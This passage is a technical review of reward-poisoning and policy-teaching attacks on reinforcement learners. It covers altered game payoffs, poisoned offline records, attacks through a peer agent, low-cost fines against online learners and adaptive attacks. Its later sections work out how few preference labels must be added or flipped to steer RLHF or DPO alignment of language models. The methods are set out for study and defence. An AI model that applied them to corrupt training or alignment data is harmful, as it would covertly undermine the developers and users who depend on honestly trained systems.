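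The changes to the rewards can be small. In a simplified version of two-finger Morra, agent 1 loses 1/12 per round on average. The algorithm made the game fair without altering the equilibrium by raising one payoff from 2 to 2.04 and two others from −3 to −2.86. In rock-paper-scissors-fire-water, fire beats rock, paper and scissors, each of those beats water, and water beats fire. In the original equilibrium, agents play fire and water a third of the time each and the other actions a ninth each. To make all five equally likely, the algorithm only had to triple the stakes when fire meets water. The algorithm also scales well for single-step games. With 512 actions per agent, or about 260,000 payoffs, it took roughly 10 seconds on a laptop.

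These costs count every altered payoff once. Wu and colleagues also consider a designer who pays in every round, but only for the change to the outcome that occurs. If the target is not random, this cost can be zero even when the target was not an equilibrium before. Suppose two agents each show heads or tails, and agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if they match and loses 1 if they do not. The designer wants both to show heads. It changes agent 1's payoff when agent 1 shows heads and agent 2 shows tails from −1 to 1.1. If agent 1 shows heads, agent 2 now loses 1.1 by showing tails and only 1 by showing heads. Both therefore show heads in every round, and the designer pays nothing because the altered outcome never occurs.

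Under k-implementation, the same target would cost 2 per round, the amount agent 2 could gain by switching to tails. Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer can only add to payoffs, so it has to compensate agent 2, while Wu and colleagues' designer can threaten agent 2 with a larger loss.

Their results do not cover games with more than two agents or games in which both agents can gain. They also leave open the case where the designer cares which actions the agents use but not how often.

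### Making the target dominant in recorded data

Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier studied agents that learn a game from a shared record of past play. There can be any number of agents, and their interests need not conflict. An attacker alters the recorded rewards before the agents see them. Because the attacker does not know how the agents learn, it makes the target policy strictly dominant, which means that in every state and at every step, each agent's target action must have a Q value at least ι higher than any of that agent's other actions, whatever the other agents do at that step.

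Careful learners allow for errors in their estimates, so the attacker compares the lowest plausible Q value of the target action with the highest plausible Q value of each alternative. If the cost is the sum of the changes, the problem is still a linear program. But the record must include every combination of the agents' actions in every state and at every step, or the attack cannot work against some learners.

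The attacker could instead treat each agent as if it were alone, using the methods for single agents, but this can cost far more. Wu and colleagues show why with a game in which the target is for both agents to choose action 1:

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 takes action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already better by 1 for each agent, whatever the other does. If the required margin is 1 and there is enough data to ignore estimation errors, the attacker doesn't need to change any rewards.

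Suppose the 20 recorded rounds include each mismatched pair of actions in the table 9 times and each matched pair once. If agent 1's rewards are grouped only by its own action, it earned 3 once and 1 nine times with action 1, for an average of 1.2. With action 2, it earned 2 nine times and 0 once, for an average of 1.8, so action 1 looks worse by 0.6. To make action 1 look better by 1, the attacker would have to change agent 1's ten rewards for one of the actions by a total of 16, or spread the same total over both actions. Agent 2's data look the same, so the total change for both agents would be 32 instead of 0.

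Wu and colleagues estimate the cost of the joint attack from dominance gaps. For each agent and each combination of the other agents' actions, the gap is how much the target action's reward would have to rise to beat every alternative by the margin. In a one-step game where every combination of actions appears equally often in the record, the minimum cost is the sum of the gaps multiplied by the number of times each combination appears, apart from a minor correction.

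When costs are counted this way, promising rewards that never have to be paid is no longer an advantage. The table below applies both methods to the service-provider game, with one record of each outcome and no margin.

| Target | Promised payments that fall due | Total change to recorded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 fast, agent 2 slow | 0 | 5 |
| Both fast | 2 | 2 |
| Both slow | 8 | 8 |

For the first target, the attacker must add 1 to agent 1's reward for sharing the fast provider and 4 to agent 2's reward for sharing the slow one. The attacker bears this cost even though neither outcome will occur, because it has to alter the recorded rewards in advance. A designer who only promised the same additions would pay nothing.

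The number of gaps also grows exponentially with the number of agents. With $n$ agents and $A$ actions each, there are $nA^{n-1}$ gaps in each state at each step. If each agent has two actions, there are 4 gaps for two agents, 5,120 for ten and more than 10 million for twenty. Wu and colleagues construct games in which the attacker has to close all of them.

Making the target a Nash equilibrium would require far fewer comparisons, because each agent's target action would only have to be best when the others take theirs. Ten agents with two actions each would need only ten comparisons per state and step. But the attacker would then depend on every agent expecting the others to take their target actions, and on the agents not settling on a different equilibrium. Wu and colleagues say the number of comparisons in their method is exponential because they assume so little about the learners.

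### Acting only through another agent

Sometimes the designer cannot change rewards but controls one of the agents. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes the policy of a learner's peer so that the learner's best response is the target policy. The cost is how far the peer departs from its default policy.

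In their simplest example, the peer chooses a or b, and the learner chooses a, chooses b or does nothing. The learner gets 1 for matching the peer, $r$ for doing nothing and 0 for a mismatch. By default, the peer always chooses a. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing, and wants that choice to earn the learner at least ε more than a or b would. If the peer chooses a with probability $p$, the learner can expect $p$ from choosing a or $1-p$ from choosing b. The larger of these is never less than 0.5, so the attack can work only if $r$ is at least 0.5 + ε.

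With $r$ at 0.7 and ε at 0.1, the peer must choose a between 40% and 60% of the time. The smallest change from its default is to choose a 60% of the time, which lowers one probability by 0.4 and raises the other by 0.4, at a cost of 0.8. With $r$ at 0.4, no peer policy works. An attacker who could change rewards would only have to raise $r$ to 1 + ε.

In larger problems, it is hard even to tell whether any peer policy can make the learner adopt the target. Mohammadi and colleagues proved that this decision problem is NP-hard. The peer's policy affects both the rewards the learner receives in each state and how often the learner visits that state. The learner's score multiplies these two quantities, so the constraints are no longer linear. By contrast, when reward changes are unrestricted, it is always possible to make the learner adopt a named target.

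Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy every clause in a list. Each clause offers three options, such as "x is true", "y is false" and "z is true", and at least one must hold. In the game, the agents land in a random clause and the peer picks one of its options:

- If the peer picks "x is true", the target policy tells the learner to go on to a state for x, although it could take a sure payment instead. Going on is worthwhile only if the learner's expected reward in that state is above 1.
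- If the peer picks "x is false", the target policy tells the learner to leave with nothing, although it could go on to the same state for x. Leaving is worthwhile only if the expected reward there is below 0.

The peer's behaviour in x's state determines that reward, which cannot be both above 1 and below 0, so the peer must never pick "x is true" in one clause and "x is false" in another. A peer policy that induces the target gives a consistent set of choices that satisfies every clause, and any solution to the 3-SAT problem gives such a policy.

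If a suitable peer policy exists, its cost is at least

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{\|\chi_0\|_\infty}{\|R\|_\infty+\gamma\,\|V\|_\infty}.$$

Here $\|\chi_0\|_\infty$ is the largest gap between the target and a neighbour policy under the peer's default behaviour, before adding any margin. It is taken only over states that the learner visits under the target whatever the peer does. $\|R\|_\infty$ is the learner's largest absolute reward, and $\|V\|_\infty$ is the largest state value under the target and the default. Both appear in the denominator because the peer can only redirect the learner among existing rewards and states. The more those differ in value, the larger the effect a small change in the peer's behaviour can have.

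The example with $r$ at 0.7 has only one decision, so γ is 0. Doing nothing falls 0.3 short of choosing $a$, and the largest reward is 1. The lower limit is therefore 0.15, well below the true cost of 0.8.

The problem becomes convex if the peer cannot affect transitions and the target policy visits every state whatever the peer does. The attacker can then find the peer policy that gives the target its largest guaranteed lead and mix it with the default. In the example, that policy is a coin flip, which gives doing nothing a lead of 0.2. The minimum-cost solution follows the coin flip 80% of the time and the default 20% of the time, so the peer chooses a with probability 0.6. Mohammadi and colleagues' general upper limit is 1.6 here, because it allows for the two policies having nothing in common.

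For other problems, the researchers suggest a search that treats the visit frequencies as fixed, solves a convex program for a small change in the peer's policy, and then recalculates the frequencies. They tested it on a nine-state navigation problem and on a warehouse where the peer controls demand and the learner decides how much stock to buy. The search found lower-cost attacks than simpler methods, including one that ignored cost and one that took larger steps. The attack became harder when the learner was further from optimal or the attacker had less control over the peer. In some settings the search found no solution, although one may have existed.

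## How does the same optimisation serve an attack on an agent that is still learning?

An attacker who wants a learner to adopt a target policy solves the same optimisation problem as a teacher. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) treats "policy teaching" as another name for this kind of attack. The two cases differ in what the cost represents and in what the agent actually receives. If the agent learns by acting, the attacker has to keep altering rewards while it learns, and this changes which alteration has the lowest cost.

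### What changes when the designer is an attacker

An attacker's cost represents the risk of discovery, rather than the money or effort that a teacher usually spends, but Rakhsha and colleagues measure it with the same norms. None of these norms models a detector, so a low cost is only a rough sign that the attacker is safe. For example, one large change and a hundred small ones can add up to the same total, but a monitor might catch one pattern and miss the other.

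A teacher's bonuses are real rewards, whereas an attacker changes only the reward signal. In the two-state example, a teacher's bonus of 1 for every move gives a total of 10 to an agent that always moves. If an attacker instead adds 1 to the signal for each move, the agent still records a total of 10, but it has earned 0 by the original rewards.

The attacker changes the rewards without the learner's consent or knowledge. A person could quit a scheme full of fines, but the learner treats fines as part of its environment, so the attacker can use punishments freely.

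These attacks are most plausible where the public supplies the rewards, as when a recommendation system learns from clicks and purchases. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* cites the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks soon after its release. Tay is evidence that hostile feedback can corrupt a learner, but those users were not minimising any cost.

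### Why a good learner ends up following the target

The planner in earlier sections receives the altered rewards all at once and solves for the best policy. A learner that starts without knowing the rewards or the transitions has to try actions and observe the resulting rewards and states. At each step, the attacker sees the state and the action and can replace the reward before it reaches the learner.

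An agent that is still learning may never settle on one policy, so Rakhsha and colleagues judge the attack by two averages. The average mismatch is the share of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target policy's. The average cost is the total change to the rewards divided by the number of steps.

The attack computes one altered reward function $R'$ in advance, under which the target policy outscores every other policy by at least ε, and then draws all the learner's rewards from it. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses, only that the learner's regret, here its total shortfall against the best policy, grows more slowly than time. Since the target is the best policy under $R'$, a learner with low regret cannot depart from it very often.

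To turn this into a number, take an agent that maximises long-run average reward. Let $\rho$ be the target's score under $R'$, and let $V(s)$ be the extra reward, over and above $\rho$ per step, that an agent following the target can expect from starting in $s$. The Q value of an action is then

$$Q(s,a) = R'(s,a) - \rho + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S_{\text{next}})\bigr].$$

Write $g(s,a) = V(s) - Q(s,a)$ for the loss from taking action $a$ once instead of the target's action. Rearranging gives the reward at each step:

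$$R'(s,a) = \rho - g(s,a) + V(s) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(S_{\text{next}})\bigr].$$

Summing this over $T$ steps cancels the last two terms except for the values of the first and last states, because each next state becomes the current state. The expected total loss therefore equals the expected regret plus the difference between those two values, which is at most $2\|V\|_\infty$, twice the largest absolute state value.

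The loss is zero whenever the learner takes the target's action. Any other action loses at least $\varepsilon/\mu_{\max}$, by the identity that turns a score margin into a Q-value margin. Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest occupancy that any neighbour policy has in the state where it departs from the target. Dividing the total loss by the smallest possible loss per departure gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{departures in } T \text{ steps}] \;\le\; \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] + 2\,\|V\|_\infty\Bigr).$$

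The second term in the brackets does not grow with time. If regret grows more slowly than time, so does the number of departures, and the average mismatch tends to zero.

We can check the bound on a modified version of the two-state example. Suppose the agent slips one time in ten and lands in the state it did not choose, so that every policy visits both states. The attacker wants the agent to move at every step and subtracts 2 from the reward for staying, so staying now earns −1 and moving still earns 0. The two states are equally good, so $V$ is zero in both. The neighbour that stays in A and moves in B spends 90% of its time in A and scores −0.9. The margin and $\mu_{\max}$ are therefore both 0.9, so the expected number of departures is at most the expected regret. The two are equal here because each stay loses exactly 1.

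For a learner whose regret after $T$ steps is the square root of $T$, that means 100 departures from the chosen policy in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in the first million, so the mismatch falls from 1% of steps to 0.1%.

In the longer version of their paper, Rakhsha and colleagues extend the argument to agents that discount future rewards. They count the agent's suboptimal steps, on which it takes an action that no near-optimal policy would take. If the target policy beats every other policy by ε, it is the only one within ε of the best, so every step that departs from it is suboptimal. Any limit on the learner's suboptimal steps therefore also limits its departures from the target.

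### Why the cheapest change becomes expensive

The bound holds for any reward function that gives the target policy the required margin, including the minimum-cost one for attacking a planner. But that reward function usually changes the rewards for the target policy's own actions, which a compliant learner takes almost all the time. The better the attack works, the more often the attacker has to alter the reward, up to nearly every step for as long as the agent keeps learning.

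A non-target-only change avoids the problem because the attacker alters a reward only when the learner departs from the target. The table compares three changes to the slippery two-state example. Each gives the action of moving a Q-value margin of 1, and in each case the learner departs from the target √T times.

| Change made in both states | Largest single change | Average cost over 10,000 steps | Average cost over 1,000,000 steps |
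|---|---|---|---|
| Staying −1, moving +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving +2 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.998 |
| Staying −2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

The change in the first row has the lowest cost against a planner, whether cost is measured by the Euclidean norm or by the largest change. Against a learner, it costs 50 times as much as the fine over 10,000 steps and 500 times as much over a million.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove the general version. If cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, an attacker who changes rewards only for non-target actions has an expected average cost of at most the largest fine times the bound on departures from the target policy, divided by $T$. This average cost tends to zero whenever the agent's regret grows more slowly than $T$. The attacker can compute the fines with the same formula used against a planning agent.

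The total cost of the attack still grows, though more slowly than time, and most of it falls early on, when the learner is still trying everything. The result also requires that the attacker can set the fine for each action separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* proves that if rewards have to be a linear function of given features, then in some environments no attack has a sublinear total cost.

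A larger margin only adds to the cost of attacking a planner, but with a learner it raises each fine and can reduce the number of fines, because ε is in the denominator of the bound. In the two-state example, a Q-value margin of $m$ needs a fine of $1+m$ and allows at most $1/m$ departures per unit of regret, so the total cost is at most $1+1/m$ times the regret. This limit is 11 times the regret for a margin of 0.1 and twice the regret for a margin of 1. Larger margins do not help indefinitely, because they also widen the range of rewards, and a learner's regret usually grows with that range.

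The same approach works for transitions. The attacker leaves the target's own transitions alone and redirects the other actions towards less valuable states, provided the conditions for a feasible redirection hold. But redirection can make some states very hard to reach, and some learners' regret grows with the travel time between states. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore warn that an attacker with limited steps should not push the transition probabilities too close to zero.

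### What happened in simulation

Rakhsha and colleagues tested the argument on their four-state chain, where the target policy is always to go right. They set the state reward that had varied in the planning tests to −2.5 and required a score margin of 0.1. The learner used UCRL, which has a proven regret bound and acts on the most optimistic model its data allow. The attacker did not use any knowledge of the learner's algorithm. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs and measured cost as the sum of the changes divided by time.

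The experiments compared unrestricted reward changes with non-target-only changes, which alter rewards only for actions outside the target policy. The unrestricted change was computed twice, once to minimise the largest change and once to minimise the sum. The experiments made the same comparison for transitions and also included a learner that was not attacked. Under the non-target-only changes, the learner came to follow the target and the average cost kept falling towards zero. Under the unrestricted changes, the total cost grew in proportion to time, as the theory predicts. In the planning tests on the same chain, however, the unrestricted changes had the lower cost. A nine-state navigation problem gave the same pattern.

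The longer paper repeated the tests with joint changes to rewards and transitions, and added a second learner that used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of every Q value. Mismatch and cost were again low under the non-target-only change, but they levelled off instead of continuing to fall. Rakhsha and colleagues attribute this to the learner's constant exploration rate of 0.001. With two actions to choose from, an agent exploring at that rate will depart from the target about once in 2,000 steps however long it learns, and the attacker has to penalise it each time.

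These simulations confirm the theory on problems that meet its assumptions, but they are too small to show how well the attack would work when a learner must generalise across states. Rakhsha and colleagues also note that their experiments do not show which kinds of learning algorithm are most vulnerable.

### An attacker who starts out knowing nothing

So far the attacker has known the original rewards and transitions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* argues that an attacker can get this knowledge in a small problem, but not easily in large environments and modern deep learning systems.

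The 2021 paper by Rakhsha and colleagues removes the assumption for small problems. Its attacker faces $L$ learners that act one after another in the same environment for $T$ steps each, as autopilots or personal assistants might. The attacker sees only states, actions and rewards, and knows nothing about the learners' algorithms except that they learn efficiently.

The attacker sacrifices some of the early learners to find out how the environment works. It gives them rewards that favour no action over any other, so an efficient learner has to try every action in every state many times, and the attacker collects the data. If the learner neglected one action, it could not tell this environment from one where that action was slightly better, and it would often choose wrongly.

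For the remaining learners, the attacker uses fines large enough to work in every environment that fits the data. It compares the highest plausible Q value of each rival action with the lowest plausible Q value of the target action, much as Wu and colleagues' attacker does with recorded games. The extra fine needed to cover uncertainty about the environment shrinks as the data accumulate.

The cost bound has two parts. The first comes from exploration, which the attacker needs only because it lacks full knowledge. The number of learners used for exploration grows only with the logarithm of $L$, so their share of the average cost vanishes as $L$ increases. The second part is close to the cost for an attacker with full knowledge, and it vanishes as $T$ increases.

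The conditions are demanding, however. Every policy must visit every state, and each learner must usually finish with a policy whose score is very close to the best. If the smallest occupancy is 0.01, the score must be within about 0.0035 of the best. With four states and two actions, a learner must miss this standard less than one time in 64. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* obtains a related result for attacks on a single learner in linear MDPs, also under several technical conditions. The total cost over $T$ steps grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$, so the attacker may need 10,000 times as many steps to cut the average cost per step by a factor of ten.

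### When every change has to be small

The fines so far had no size limit, but a large change to a single reward might be impossible or obvious. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* caps the attacker's change to each reward at Δ and examines how large Δ must be for the attack to succeed.

The victim is a Q-learner. After each step, it moves its value estimate for the action it just took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random.

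The proof of the safety result compares the real learner with two imaginary learners that have the same experiences. One always receives Δ more than the true reward, and the other always receives Δ less. If the attacker changes each reward by at most Δ, the real learner's estimates stay between theirs. The estimates therefore end up within $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the true Q values $Q^*$, the same bound as for a planner whose rewards change by at most Δ. The proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state and to adjust its estimates less and less in response to each new reward.

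The attacker can thus raise one Q value and lower another by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ each. If two actions differ by more than twice that amount, their order cannot change. This leads to two thresholds. Let $\pi^*$ be the original optimal policy and $\pi^{\dagger}$ the target:

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_1 &= \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Bigl[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\ne\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Bigr],\\
\Delta_2 &= \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Bigl[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\Bigr].
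\end{aligned}$$

If Δ is below $\Delta_1$, the attacker cannot reverse even the closest decision, and the learner ends up with the original optimal policy. If Δ is below $\Delta_2$, the attacker cannot make the hardest reversal that the target policy requires, so the learner never permanently adopts the whole target. Between the two thresholds, the attacker may still be able to corrupt some of the learner's choices.

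Success is guaranteed above a third threshold:

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Bigl[\max_{a\ne\pi^{\dagger}(s)}Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\Bigr]_+.$$

The proof reuses the construction that Ma and colleagues used to derive an upper limit on the cost of attacking a planner. This construction gives a fixed set of rewards, under which the Q-learner departs from the target policy for only a finite expected number of steps.

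In the original two-state example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the first two thresholds are both 0.05 and the third is 0.95. A fixed change actually requires a Δ of just over 0.5, because moving all four rewards to 0.5 makes the agent indifferent. When the target differs from the optimal policy, $\Delta_3$ exceeds $\Delta_2$ by the same factor that separates Ma and colleagues' two limits on the largest change, so the theorems leave a wide range of Δ undecided.

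The paper's main test is a chain of five states with a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gives 1. The attacker wants the agent to go right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should keep bumping into the wall. $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are both 0.0069, and $\Delta_3$ is 0.132. In practice, attacks also succeeded with a limit of 0.1, which confirms that $\Delta_3$ is higher than necessary.

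### Changes that follow the learner's progress

With a limit of 0.2, the fixed change worked slowly on this chain. Over 1,000 trials of 100,000 steps each, the learner's Q values disagreed with the target policy for an average of 9,430 steps. The agent cannot learn to bump into the wall at the far end until it gets there. It starts next to the goal and soon learns to go right, so it reaches the far end only through a run of random moves to the left. If it picks a random action one time in ten, this takes about 8,000 steps on average, and adding one more state to the chain would make it take about 19 times longer.

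An adaptive attacker also watches the learner's current Q values and uses them to choose each change. It can make going left look attractive for a while, lead the agent to the far end, set its behaviour there, and then work back towards the start. One such attack reduced the disagreement from 9,430 steps to 30.4. It had a higher limit of 1 on each change, but this does not explain most of the difference, since fixed changes improved only a little with the same limit. With a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

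The theory supports the distinction. For fixed changes, the bound on the number of steps depends on how long the learner takes to try every action in every state, and for a learner that explores at random this time can grow exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attack has the bound

$$\frac{k\,|S|\,|A|\,H}{1-\eta} \;+\; \frac{|A|}{1-\eta}\Bigl(\frac{|A|}{\eta}\Bigr)^{k} D,$$

where $k$ is the number of states in which the attacker cares what the agent does, $H$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\eta$ is the exploration rate. $D$ is the longest expected travel time between two states for an agent that takes the quickest route, apart from its random moves. The bound assumes that the limit on each change never gets in the attacker's way.

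For a fixed $k$, the bound grows polynomially with the number of states in a grid world. But with two actions and an exploration rate of 0.1, each additional state that the attacker cares about multiplies the second term by 20. If the attacker cares about all four states before the goal in the five-state chain, the bound exceeds 350,000 steps, but the attack needed 30. The experiments suggest that the bound is far too pessimistic. On chains of 3 to 12 states, the number of steps grew roughly linearly for adaptive attacks and exponentially for fixed ones.

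The researchers also trained a neural network to choose the changes, treating the learner's Q values as part of the state of the attacker's own MDP. When trained from scratch, the network did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests, probably because it seldom found the remote states. When training started from the hand-designed adaptive attack, the network reduced the time the learner spent off the target policy to 13 steps on the five-state chain. In one test on a ten-by-ten grid, it cut the time needed from about 1,000 steps to about 500.

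These step counts are not comparable with the average mismatch in Rakhsha and colleagues' experiments, because the counts include every step on which the learner's Q values are wrong in any state the attacker cares about, even if the agent is in another state. On the chain, the agent probably spent most of the 9,430 steps going right, as the target requires, and Rakhsha and colleagues would count those steps as compliance.

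How slowly a fixed change works also depends on the learner. A Q-learner that explores at random reaches distant states by chance, whereas UCRL directs its exploration toward what it has tried least and so usually reaches them much sooner. A more capable learner is therefore easier to steer with a fixed change.

An adaptive attack needs more information and more freedom than fixed fines do. The attacker must see the learner's Q values at every step, whereas fixed fines require only some assurance that the learner is efficient. Rakhsha and colleagues point out that the study of adaptive attacks does not measure the total change to the rewards. An attack that installs the target policy within 30 steps may have to keep altering rewards afterwards, because the original rewards would otherwise lead the learner back towards its old policy.

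## Can a policy be induced by altering training data or human preferences?

Some designers can change only the records from which an agent learns, not the rewards it receives. They can still induce a policy, but how much they must alter the records depends on how many other records inform the same choice.

### Editing recorded rewards

The agent in Ma and colleagues' work averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, so shifting an estimate requires a larger total change to the rewards when that action has more records in that state.

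The two-state example has four records. Suppose the record of staying in A appears four times instead of once. To lower the agent's estimate of that reward by 1, the designer must lower the four recorded rewards by a total of 4. The Euclidean norm of the change is 2 if the designer lowers each copy by 1, and 4 if the designer lowers a single copy by 4.

The designer still wants the agent to move at every step, with a Q-value margin of 1. As the record of staying in A becomes more common, the cheapest solution relies on it less and changes the rarer records more:

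| Copies of "stay in A" | Change to each copy | Change to "move from A" | Total Euclidean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.57 | +1.47 | 2.39 |
| 100 | −0.04 | +2.06 | 2.80 |

The cost never exceeds 2.83, because the designer can always leave the staying records unchanged and add 2 to each reward for moving. But if all four records appear 100 times, the designer has no rare records to change instead, and the cost rises from 2 to 20. The sum of the changes rises from 4 to 400, while the largest single change stays at 1. This is why Ma and colleagues' general limits on the cost include the number of records.

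The maze datasets had one record for each action in each state, so the experiments did not test the effect of repeated records. In the second maze, the agent could go to a nearby goal with a reward of 1 or a distant goal with a reward of 2, and every ordinary step gave a reward of −1. The agent originally preferred the nearby goal. Sending it to the distant goal required a change to the rewards with a Euclidean norm of 0.38, about 3% of the norm of the original rewards, compared with 12% in the first maze.

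The simulated vehicle needed an even smaller change, about 0.6% of the original norm. Its loss function has only 18 parameters fitted to 400 rewards, so many different sets of edits have the same effect, and the designer can choose the smallest.

### How comparisons become a policy

Developers of language models often have no numerical rewards for the model's answers, so they ask annotators which of two answers to a prompt is better. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and theorists usually treat each answer as a single decision.

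Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a policy in two stages. The first trains a reward model, which assigns a number $r$ to each answer. It assumes that an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$ with probability

$$\Pr(y \succ z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}},$$

and training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer $y$, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

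The second stage optimises the policy, often with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The objective is the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage. The best policy chooses each answer $y$ with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The formula for the best policy also works in reverse: any policy π is the best one for rewards whose gap between $y$ and $z$ is

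$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}.$$

DPO adjusts the policy until these implied gaps fit the comparisons. With a sufficiently flexible model and perfect training, both methods therefore give the same result. If $n_y$ annotators prefer $y$ and $n_z$ prefer $z$, the learned policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(z)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\left(\frac{n_y}{n_z}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

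This formula shows what a designer gains by tampering with the data. If the votes are split 80 to 20, the designer can create a tie by flipping 30 labels or adding 60 comparisons. Reversing the original four-to-one ratio takes 60 flips or 300 additions. A flip shifts the ratio more than an addition because it takes a vote from one answer and gives it to the other.

A small β magnifies the effect of each flip. Suppose the reference policy treats the two answers equally and the vote is 51 to 49. With β at 1, the learned policy chooses $y$ 51% of the time, and two flips reduce that to 49%. With β at 0.1, the same two flips reduce it from 60% to 40%. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, also found that a language model with 7 billion parameters was easier to corrupt when β was lower.

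### How many comparisons must the designer add?

Real reward models compute rewards from features that many answers share, rather than storing a separate number for each answer, so a comparison about one prompt also affects others. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who can add comparisons to a preference data set and wants to add as few as possible. In this setting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the designer can invent a pair of answers with any difference in features.

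Start with an empty data set. Training also penalises large weights, by λ/2 times the squared length of the weight vector ω. If the designer adds $n$ identical comparisons whose answers differ by $x$ in their features, training settles where the pull of the comparisons balances the penalty:

$$\lambda\,\omega=\frac{n\,x}{1+e^{\omega\cdot x}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda\,\|\omega\|^2=n\,\frac{\omega\cdot x}{1+e^{\omega\cdot x}}.$$

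The last fraction is at most about 0.278, whatever answers the designer chooses. The designer therefore needs at least $\lambda\|\omega\|^2/0.278$ comparisons, rounded up, and this many are enough if the feature difference is well chosen. For $\lambda = 1$ and target weights of length 5, the minimum is 90 comparisons.

If RLHF does not penalise departures from the reference policy, the weights only have to make the target policy score higher than its neighbours. The designer can shrink the weights by accepting a smaller score margin, and if the margin is small enough, a single comparison will do. If RLHF does penalise departures, the weights must also overcome the pull of the reference policy, so their length matters.

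The formula for DPO is similar, but it uses the distance between the weights of the target and reference policies. Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of the same form, approximately $\lambda\|\theta^{\dagger}-\theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2/0.278$ when the required accuracy is high.

Existing data can make the designer's task much harder. If the data set already contains $\bar n$ comparisons, the upper limit for RLHF with single decisions becomes

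$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega\|^2+2\,\bar n\,\|\omega\|}{0.278}.$$

With 1,000 existing comparisons, the limit in the example rises from 90 to about 36,000. That many additions are enough but may not be necessary. If the existing data already lead to the target, the designer needs to add none.

To compare the two methods, Nika and colleagues divide the lower limit for DPO by the upper limit for RLHF. They conclude that DPO becomes less vulnerable relative to RLHF as the target gets farther from the reference policy. But the lower limit for DPO subtracts the number of existing comparisons, so it can fall below zero, where it gives no information. With λ at 1 and a distance of 10, this happens once the data set contains about 359 comparisons. With the 42,537 comparisons in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, the distance would have to exceed 109 for the limit to be positive. Nika and colleagues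 consider large distances realistic, but the theorem still gives little guidance for a large data set unless the penalty on the weights is also large.

### How many labels must the designer flip?

An annotator can usually choose only the label. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the fewest label flips that produce a given reward model when the features are fixed.

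Their method uses redundancy in the data. The labels affect the fitted weights only through one total per feature, which is the sum over all comparisons of the preferred answer's value minus the other answer's, so two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. Suppose there is one feature, and the preferred answers in three comparisons score higher on it by 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the third label has the same effect as flipping the first two, so one flip can replace two.

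If each comparison has many annotators, the designer can treat the share of votes for each answer as a continuous number. Finding the smallest change that gives the right totals is then a convex program, or a linear program if the cost is the number of flips. When there are many more comparisons than features, the designer has many solutions to choose from. In synthetic tests, Kusaka and colleagues began to save flips when there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Adding features imposes more conditions, so it can raise the minimum cost but cannot lower it.

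When each comparison has only one annotator, the designer must either flip the whole label or leave it unchanged. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied such flips under DPO, for policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. They found that flipping a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, β times the difference in features between the two answers, whatever the current policy.

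The gradient must be zero where training ends, so to make training end at the target, the designer must find flips whose vectors sum to the negative of the original gradient there. Each flip is all or nothing, like an item in the knapsack problem, and even deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general.

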